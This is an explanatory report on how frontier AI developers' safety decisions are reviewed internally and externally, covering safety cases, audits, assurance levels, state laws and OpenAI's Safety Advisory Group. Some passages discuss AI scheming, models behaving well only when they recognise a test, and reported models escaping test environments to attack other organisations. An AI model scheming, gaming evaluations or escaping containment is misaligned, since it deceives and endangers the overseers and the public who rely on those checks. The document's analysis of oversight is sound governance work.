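# Internal advisory groups and external reviewers in frontier AI developers' safety decisions

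## Who reviews a frontier AI safety decision, and why independence matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies repeatedly have to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. Each time, someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and usually someone else reviews that judgement. The reviewers may be colleagues, executives, directors or people from outside organisations, and they differ widely in their access to information and their power to stop a decision.

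Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they assess severe risks and decide whether to go ahead. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists features the frameworks share, including conditions for halting deployment or development, a timetable for testing, and an intention to have some internal and external oversight. The halting conditions depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give a beginner real help with a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a different decision process.

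Ideally, the document under review is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers maintain such a case from the start of development through decommissioning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI companies, which should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Practice is some way behind, so a reviewer today may well be reading something looser. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk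 Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

### From test results to release

Consider a hypothetical case in which a developer has just trained a model called Heron. In tests, Heron guides volunteers through laboratory steps well enough to cross the company's threshold for biological risk. The company wants to release it in six weeks.

Safety staff write the assessment. They report the test results, describe the filter meant to block dangerous biology questions, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Their role is formally only to advise, but they have a lot of influence because they choose which tests to run and how to word their doubts.

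Colleagues then challenge the draft. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises how this works under OpenAI's new training guidelines. A second colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The challenge is still only advice, so if Heron's challenger thinks the filter is too weak and the executive in charge disagrees, Heron ships anyway.

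Some frameworks do not clearly assign anyone to challenge management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they designate people to advise and challenge management about risk, and gave Amazon 10 percent. Amazon's evaluation team reports any crossed threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make the go/no-go decision, but nobody in this process has the stated job of challenging them.

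An executive whose signature Heron needs can decide whether to approve the release or hold it up. Several executives might instead each hold a veto, as 卜 reported of the senior leaders who review OpenAI's training cases. Any one of them can then block the run, but none can approve it alone. A veto is only effective if its holder is willing to use it, and an executive who is also responsible for the launch date has reasons to hesitate.

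Directors are the next reviewers, and their options depend heavily on when they learn of the decision. If the board gets the Heron file a week before launch, it can ask for a delay and may have the right to overrule management. If it only reads a summary after the public has had the model for a month, it can still demand changes or a withdrawal. Withdrawal is no longer possible, however, if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

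Outsiders may get involved at several points. The company might give a testing organisation access to Heron for a few weeks, or show another organisation its written assessment, or do neither and let critics comment on whatever it publishes on release day. These outsiders can only advise unless a contract or law gives them more power. Their influence depends on what they can say in public and how much the executives care about it.

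The same model can go through this process more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. A company could let its own engineers use Heron for months after a limited check, then review it much more thoroughly for public release.

### Four kinds of review

| Kind | Who does it | What they examine |
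|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The developer's own staff or executives | Test results, safeguards and the written assessment |
| Board oversight | Directors, or a body that appoints directors, who are not staff but owe duties to the company or its controlling body | Management's decision and how management reached it |
| External testing | Outsiders with access to the model | The model's behaviour; they need not see or judge the overall safety argument |
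| External review | An organisation outside the company | The developer's evidence, reasoning or conduct |

External testing differs from external review, though people often confuse them. Elon Musk's company xAI illustrates the difference. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had commissioned outside tests, but it didn't name the testers. The deepest access it had given anyone was to a version of a model without the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, and the longest access had lasted more than five weeks. The testers could publish their findings after company review or possible redaction. This is decent access for finding out what a model can do, but it doesn't show testers whether the company's reasons for releasing the model are sound.

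It can also be unclear whether a reviewer is internal or external. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) counts METR as an external auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned it to evaluate their models. METR sees itself as a research organisation. Some scholars count any auditor that has a contract with the company as internal, which would include METR. Embedded evaluators are even harder to classify because they belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer, as in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

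### When a model can do the dangerous thing

The simplest argument for going ahead with a model, called an inability argument, is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. It is attractive because nobody has to trust the company's safeguards or the model's good behaviour.

Google DeepMind published a safety argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first premise is that to cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what setting it is in. The second premise, based on tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind released the tests, so outsiders can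 check part of the second premise themselves.

Six outsiders then each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument's clarity and evaluations but finds much of its weakness in other parts. The first premise relies on the idea that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers found little support for it beyond an analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

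The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, since Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, so they are better evidence of the limits of ordinary oversight than of what a scheming model could do deliberately. Still, they make the premise look weaker, and rerunning DeepMind's tests would not have exposed the problem.

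The reviewers also lacked information that only the company had, even though this safety case was relatively easy to review because its text and tests were public. They could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

Inability arguments also stop working once models gain the relevant abilities. The reviewers point out that DeepMind is working to build many of the abilities that would undermine its case. Situational awareness, for example, makes for a better product. Inability arguments already fail in other areas. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that recent models have crossed developers' thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological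 or nuclear weapons. Once a model crosses such a threshold, the developer has to argue instead that the model could help an attacker, but filters will block that help, monitoring will catch what the filters miss, and nobody will steal the weights. For risks that come from the model itself, the developer has to argue that the model is not inclined to do harm.

If Heron's filter misses one harmful request in a thousand, about ten of every ten thousand such requests will get through. Whether that is tolerable depends on how useful a single answer is, whether the same person can get another, and how quickly staff close the account. An outsider with ordinary public access might find a way past the filter, but cannot measure the miss rate in real traffic, read the alert log or inspect the security around the weights. Gomez and colleagues add that confidence in such filters declines as attackers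 improve, and that a filter does not prevent theft of the weights.

Claims about the model's inclinations are even harder for outsiders to check. Schuett warned that tests would become unreliable if models learned to recognise them and behaved well only while being tested. In its new guidelines, OpenAI asks training teams to track whether models do this.

The decision therefore depends on the judgement of people with access, so it matters what they stand to gain. Schuett worries that everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, because the big developers' frameworks commit them to pause if their safeguards fall short, and a pause would be extremely costly. This incentive can distort the decision even if nobody lies.

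Some evidence of this kind of pressure comes from OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, two employees warned top executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), published a few days later, reports that David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for those launches, thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its practices. These press accounts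 suggest that the worry is more than hypothetical, but they cover only one company and cannot show how often launch dates take priority over safety concerns.

### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and other large companies have long had a version of this problem, and many of them organise risk management in three "lines". The first line is the operating teams, who make the product and have the main responsibility for its risks. The second is risk functions, such as compliance or security, which support, monitor and challenge the operating teams. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines are working. Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board and take no part in running the business.

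At Heron's developer, the first line would be the team that trained the model, and the second would be a risk team with the authority to question the assessment. Internal audit would check whether the tests measured what the company thinks they measured, and whether staff followed the framework in substance or only completed its paperwork. It would not redo the assessment or vote on the launch.

This mainly gives the board more information. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

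Schuett had applied the model to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In the later article, he argues that frontier developers need the third line in particular. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and question convenient interpretations. They could hire an outside team to attack the company's security. A worried engineer could confide in them without going through management or taking sensitive information outside the company. Based on public information, Schuett thought in 2024 that no frontier developer had such a function.

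Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks, including delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he guesses that auditors would have found flaws that added weeks or months. Senior management often finds informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, which is one reason he wants outside auditors as well. Very few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but auditors there had established methods, which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

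According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors could examine the model, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) or the governance above it (who can hold a release, who can override whom). Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and interfere most with launches. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last longer. In December 2025 the team found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance, even though signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI were already expected to assign responsibility for assurance to the board.

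### Insiders and outsiders

One reason to rely on insiders is their knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply, and that outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. Insiders are also faster. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A part-time team took three months to review a single DeepMind safety case that was already public, so a review at that pace would barely finish before the next major release.

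Review also creates a security risk, because a good reviewer wants to see logs, code, unreleased models and the details of safeguards, and each extra person who sees them makes a leak more likely. A description of exactly where Heron's filter fails would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Gomez and colleagues accept that an in-house team, or a mixed team under an in-house head, reduces this risk but is somewhat less independent.

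External reviewers are useful partly because they have no launch of their own to protect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that developers write about their own systems, and the review it describes found gaps in DeepMind's case. External reviewers can also offer credibility that insiders struggle to provide, however good their work is, because a regulator or customer who reads a company's favourable verdict on its own model cannot tell whether the company assessed it carefully or reached the conclusion that suited it. An outside firm that depends on a developer's fees also has a stake in the outcome, which is why auditing standards take into account who pays the reviewer.

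In practice, internal and external reviewers rely on each other, but the terms on which they may work together are in dispute. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals were unrelated to the researchers' raising safety concerns. The researchers deny mishandling anything sensitive. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that safety staff see the risks first and need to work closely with outside experts to deal with them. They added that former colleagues had become afraid to do what had been an ordinary part of the job until the week before.

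## What analysts and laws count as independent external review

An outside organisation that reviews a developer's evidence may not be independent of the developer, and may not learn enough to say whether a model is safe to release. Policy researchers have proposed stricter standards for external review, and a few legislatures have considered or adopted parts of them. The standards differ on how much outside reviewers should see and publish, and on what they should decide.

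### Checking the procedure and judging the conclusion

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an independent outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risk.

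Suppose the framework at Heron's developer requires staff to spend two weeks attacking the biology filter, write up the results and get an executive's approval before release. A compliance reviewer would look for records of the attacks, the write-up and the executive's signature. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether two weeks was long enough, whether the attackers were skilled, and whether a filter that misses one harmful request in a thousand is safe enough for a model this capable. A company can follow a weak framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, or skip a required step and release one that turns out to be harmless.

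Compliance is easier to check, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide how much biological risk is tolerable. But the value of the check depends on how the framework is worded. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Anthropic's 2025 framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company can't violate because the wording makes consultation optional. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies specify what would trigger a consultation, and that reviewers list every commitment too vague to assess.

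A reviewer also has to turn general commitments into something checkable. The easiest way is to grade each commitment as written, which leaves a lot to interpretation. A more demanding way is to break it into controls, which are specific policies or measures that staff either have in place or don't. If the aim is to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of the threats it covers, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample. In a third method, the reviewer grades the company's processes on a five-level scale, from improvised to excellent, and usually expects them to reach the middle level. Controls make the verdict more reliable, but they can distract from the risk, since a company can hold every scheduled meeting and still misjudge the threat.

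### What a compliance review could involve

Homewood and colleagues do not set one standard. They describe three versions that a company could choose from:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Access | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations and technical systems |
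| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| If the company has broken its framework | No delay to any action | Certain actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Publication | The company acknowledges that a review took place | The public gets the overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | The public gets a summary; key stakeholders get detailed results |

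Under the minimalist version, accountants with almost no experience of frontier AI would read documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and the public would learn only that they had done so. Nuclear power has a similar practice. The industry's international association keeps its review findings confidential, but a plant may announce that a review happened. Homewood and colleagues accept that such an announcement provides minimal assurance.

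A May 2025 paper on compliance reviews proposes teams that combine Big Four accounting firms with AI evaluation firms, because no single type of firm has all the necessary skills. The Big Four know how to run compliance reviews and protect sensitive information. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI, but had never conducted a compliance review when the paper came out. To keep reviewers independent, the paper also recommends avoiding firms that sell the company other services, including model evaluations. That is hard to do with mixed teams, because the evaluation firms are the most likely to have already sold the company evaluations.

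### Frontier AI auditing and its assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask for much more in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The standards include regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies, so an auditor could find that a company followed its framework and still fell short. Internal audit of the kind Schuett recommends does not qualify, because they consider it not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

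Some analysts want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead readers about the rest. The flagship chatbot might be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. Engineers might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A company might also protect its public service carefully but leave the servers that store the model's weights exposed, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without any filter.

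No auditor can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The levels differ partly in the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal computations, and gray-box access falls between the two.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
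|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through black-box access, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access to key systems; unredacted safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
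| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision they choose to examine | Sophisticated deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

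The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, provided serious investment began soon.

AAL-1 is a low minimum standard. Auditors at this level largely take the company's statements at face value, and the paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call the result an audit. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors might report that they had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Even this sample finding is mostly about compliance, although AAL-2 auditors would also verify most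 or all of the company's safety case.

The independence rules draw on financial auditing. Individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the company, and payment should not depend on the result. The auditing firm should keep audits separate from consulting and avoid relying on one client for a large share of its income. Other professions often cap that share at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier AI has too few companies for such a strict cap. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

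The timing of a review depends on how fast its subject changes. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, while a new training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover the deployed system, and a finding would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. For Heron, an auditor's approval would specify the model version and filter settings, and engineers could not keep relying on that approval after changing the filter.

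The company's board and relevant executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could write the summary itself if the auditor attested that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. The company could also correct factual errors before publication, but its objections would go on the record.

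The paper has more than forty authors. Several work for organisations that could conduct or use such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have some interest in creating demand for audits. They also know better than most how little access outside evaluators usually get. According to the paper, most evaluators in late 2025 had the same access as ordinary users.

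### How developers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' actual practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Three of the 37 indicators concern outside scrutiny: independent review of the company's safety evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. These are in the Risk Assessment category, along with three indicators on internal testing.

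Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in this category. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The index has no separate grade for external review, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so a C+ could reflect good internal tests and weak outside scrutiny.

According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company obtains genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Experts on its panel wrote that DeepMind had "no formal audit" and that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Some developers, including OpenAI and DeepMind, paid their external testers. Other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish.

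The comment about Anthropic is hard to reconcile with *Frontier AI Auditing*, which counts METR's review of the company's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The index focuses on current flagship models, which may explain part of the difference. But the two also seem to define an audit differently, so a company that wants to advertise one can choose the less strict definition.

The index also reports that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external evaluations related to internal deployment. OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It deserves some credit for disclosing this, since readers can't tell whether the other companies do better. Still, if the main danger came from using the model inside the company, the tests were completed too late to prevent it.

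In its 2026 survey, the institute asked companies about each evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. Only five of the nine companies responded, and the institute had to assume that official statements were true. The institute also does some campaigning. One indicator elsewhere in the index gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. That indicator does not affect the Risk Assessment grades.

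The index assesses what companies promise separately from what they do. Anthropic earned a B− for its safety framework, partly because the framework provides for outside checks on procedure and external reviews of the company's risk reports, with its own rules for choosing reviewers. The Risk Assessment category covers only what companies have done.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks with wide effects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this applies to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), but that the Act is vague about what developers have to do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. The Code is voluntary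 and gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have "independent external evaluators" test their models, with two exemptions. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, a judgement based partly on comparable benchmark performance. It is also exempt if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

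Both exemptions could matter a lot. Developers often release models in families, and a new version may resemble its predecessor on benchmarks but behave differently in use. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and a company that offered poor access or restrictive terms might have more trouble finding one. The Code expects companies to give evaluators appropriate access but does not specify what that involves. The measure covers model evaluations, so a company could satisfy it through external testing without showing anyone its full argument for release.

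California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure law already in force. Large developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report must also cover "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", the wording that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* uses for both California's and New York's requirements. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could presumably comply by saying so. California's expert working group had recommended third-party audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that lawmakers left them out.

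An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their safety and security protocols each year, publish a redacted summary report, and send it to the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers then amended the act to bring it closer to California's, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audit among the provisions they dropped. The final text requires large developers only to report how far third-party evaluators took part. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its disclosure rules are not yet in force as of December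 2026.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only the act's disclosure and whistleblower duties apply when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties on safety frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028, so no audit is due yet.

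Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a shift from asking companies to document their risk processes to asking them to show that the processes work. That is a real change, but auditors will still check procedure. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits confirm companies' "compliance with their own standards". A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass more easily than a competitor that promised more. This gives companies a reason to promise less, unless customers or regulators also judge the frameworks.

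### Objections to outside review

The Frontier Model Forum accepts outside assessment but wants to keep it selective. It says third parties can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's expertise "in appropriate contexts". This leaves the company to decide which contexts are appropriate. Brundage and colleagues counter that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a warning about letting manufacturers certify their own work under commercial pressure.

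A more practical objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. An auditor needs to understand AI evaluation, security and governance, and sometimes biology or another specialised field. Many people with the right knowledge own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would let these people contribute to an audit if they disclose their holdings, but not lead one. They also propose accreditation, training for academic researchers, and teams drawn from several organisations. None of these measures would produce experienced auditors quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply would encourage auditors to cut corners. Illinois has eased the problem slightly by allowing about eighteen months between signing its law and starting the audit duty.

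Small auditing organisations also face legal risks out of proportion to their fees. A developer could sue over a critical report that damaged its share price, and developers of the riskiest systems might then struggle to find an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but add that this protection must not leave both developer and auditor free of liability for the same harm.

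Leaks are another serious concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. The usual precautions are to record which files reviewers open, divide sensitive work between them, and have them read documents in a secure room. Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders review their security under similar conditions.

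Giving outsiders safe access to a model's internals is harder than letting them review documents and interview staff, for which ordinary precautions seem good enough. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that hides the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The case for full white-box access therefore still depends on tools that nobody has shown to work at scale.

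Employees may also withhold the full truth from reviewers because they fear retaliation or worry that an honest answer would delay a launch that stands to make them a lot of money. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting, private interviews, and clear instructions from management about what staff may disclose. These measures would help with the fear of retaliation but would do less to counter the financial incentive.

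The objection about repeat clients is the hardest to answer. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. One reply is that auditors also need a good reputation, because a company gains little from the approval of a firm that nobody trusts. But the need for a good reputation did not prevent those failures in accounting, even though it is a much older profession than AI auditing and has far more clients to choose from.

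Other proposals change who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for developers to pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. This would make evaluators less dependent on pleasing any single company. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so it would matter a great deal who controlled the grants. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron. They urge progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026, before current arrangements become too established to change.

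### Seven questions to ask about a review

These standards and laws use different terms, but their requirements can be turned into seven questions about any reviewer, inside or outside the company.

1. Who appoints and removes the reviewer? Brundage and colleagues warn that companies can shop for favourable auditors, and the EU Code leaves the appointment to the developer. Removal matters too, because the threat of losing a contract can influence a reviewer who keeps it.
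2. Who pays the reviewer, and what stake does it hold? This covers fees, shares and other business with the company, which the Future of Life Institute asks about in its survey.
3. Who sets the scope? Homewood and colleagues' distinction between compliance and adequacy shows how much depends on the assignment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected.
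4. What can the reviewer see? The assurance levels depend largely on access, from a model's outputs at one end to every system and decision at the other.
5. When does the reviewer report? A report can come before training continues, before staff use the model, before release or afterwards. OpenAI's answer to the survey shows why "before release" may not be early enough.
6. What can the reviewer stop? Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay certain actions until it complies with its framework. Neither they nor Brundage and colleagues give the reviewer a veto of its own.
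7. What can the reviewer publish? The options range from nothing to a detailed report. A redaction right, which is a contractual power for the developer to remove information, can make a large difference to what the public learns.

Suppose Heron's developer hires an audit firm called Calder. The company's top lawyer chose the firm and can decline to renew its contract after a year, so Calder does badly on appointment and removal. It does better on money because the fee is fixed and makes up 6 percent of Calder's income, and nobody on the audit team owns shares in the developer. Calder can read the full risk assessment and the filter's alert log, and can interview engineers in private.

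Calder will report two weeks before Heron's public release, but four months after the developer's staff started using the model. If Calder finds a breach of the safety framework in a key area, the developer has promised to postpone the release until it fixes the problem. Calder writes the public summary itself, and the developer can remove only details that would help an attacker. The contract limits the work to checking whether staff followed the framework.

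In an interview, an engineer mentions that the team attacked Heron's biology filter only in English. The framework requires two weeks of attacks but doesn't specify languages, so there is no breach and no reason to postpone the release. Calder suspects that the filter is weaker in other languages, but its contract doesn't allow it to test this or say whether the filter is good enough. It includes the engineer's remark in the draft summary. The developer removes the remark, as it is entitled to, because it would show an attacker where to start. Heron is released on schedule, along with an accurate statement from an outside auditor that the company complied with its safety framework.

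## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of company staff that assesses how dangerous a new model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. It advises the chief executive, who can accept the advice, reject it or decide without it. OpenAI created the group in December 2023 and revised its rules in April 2025, in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework again.

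### Who sits on the group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group as an "internal, cross-functional" body of company leaders. "OpenAI Leadership" appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one year, though leadership can reappoint them for continuity. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate as well.

OpenAI defines "OpenAI Leadership" as "the CEO or a person designated by them", so one person, Sam Altman or whoever he picks, chooses the advisers and decides what to do with their advice. The rules don't prohibit him from delegating this role to the executive in charge of the launch. They also don't set the size of the group, the qualifications members need, or the grounds for removing members before their one-year term ends.

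OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework. Obsolete, a Substack newsletter about AI, capitalism and geopolitics, pointed this out the day OpenAI published it. A company spokesperson gave the newsletter one name, Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for about two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. Her term would have ended in early 2026 unless leadership renewed it, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce a successor. Without the other names, outsiders can't tell how many members work on safety and how many run products.

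### How a recommendation reaches the chief executive

If Heron's developer followed OpenAI's rules, staff would start with automated tests. Each test would have a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff would put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

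If Heron's scores are below the preset marks, the group can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. If the scores are above those marks, the group can treat the threshold as crossed or ask for a "deep dive", which could be a laboratory study, an attack on the model by experts, or any other work the group requests.

Once the group decides that Heron has crossed the biology threshold, staff must write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways Heron could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They match each one to a safeguard, present evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk.

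The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes, such as releasing Heron only to vetted customers. Staff set a target for each safeguard, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for the overall standard, so two careful members could read the same report and disagree about whether a filter that misses one harmful request in a thousand is good enough.

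The group also considers what other companies have released. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help with weaker protection, releasing Heron adds less danger, and OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these sensible limits, a careless competitor can lower the standard the group applies.

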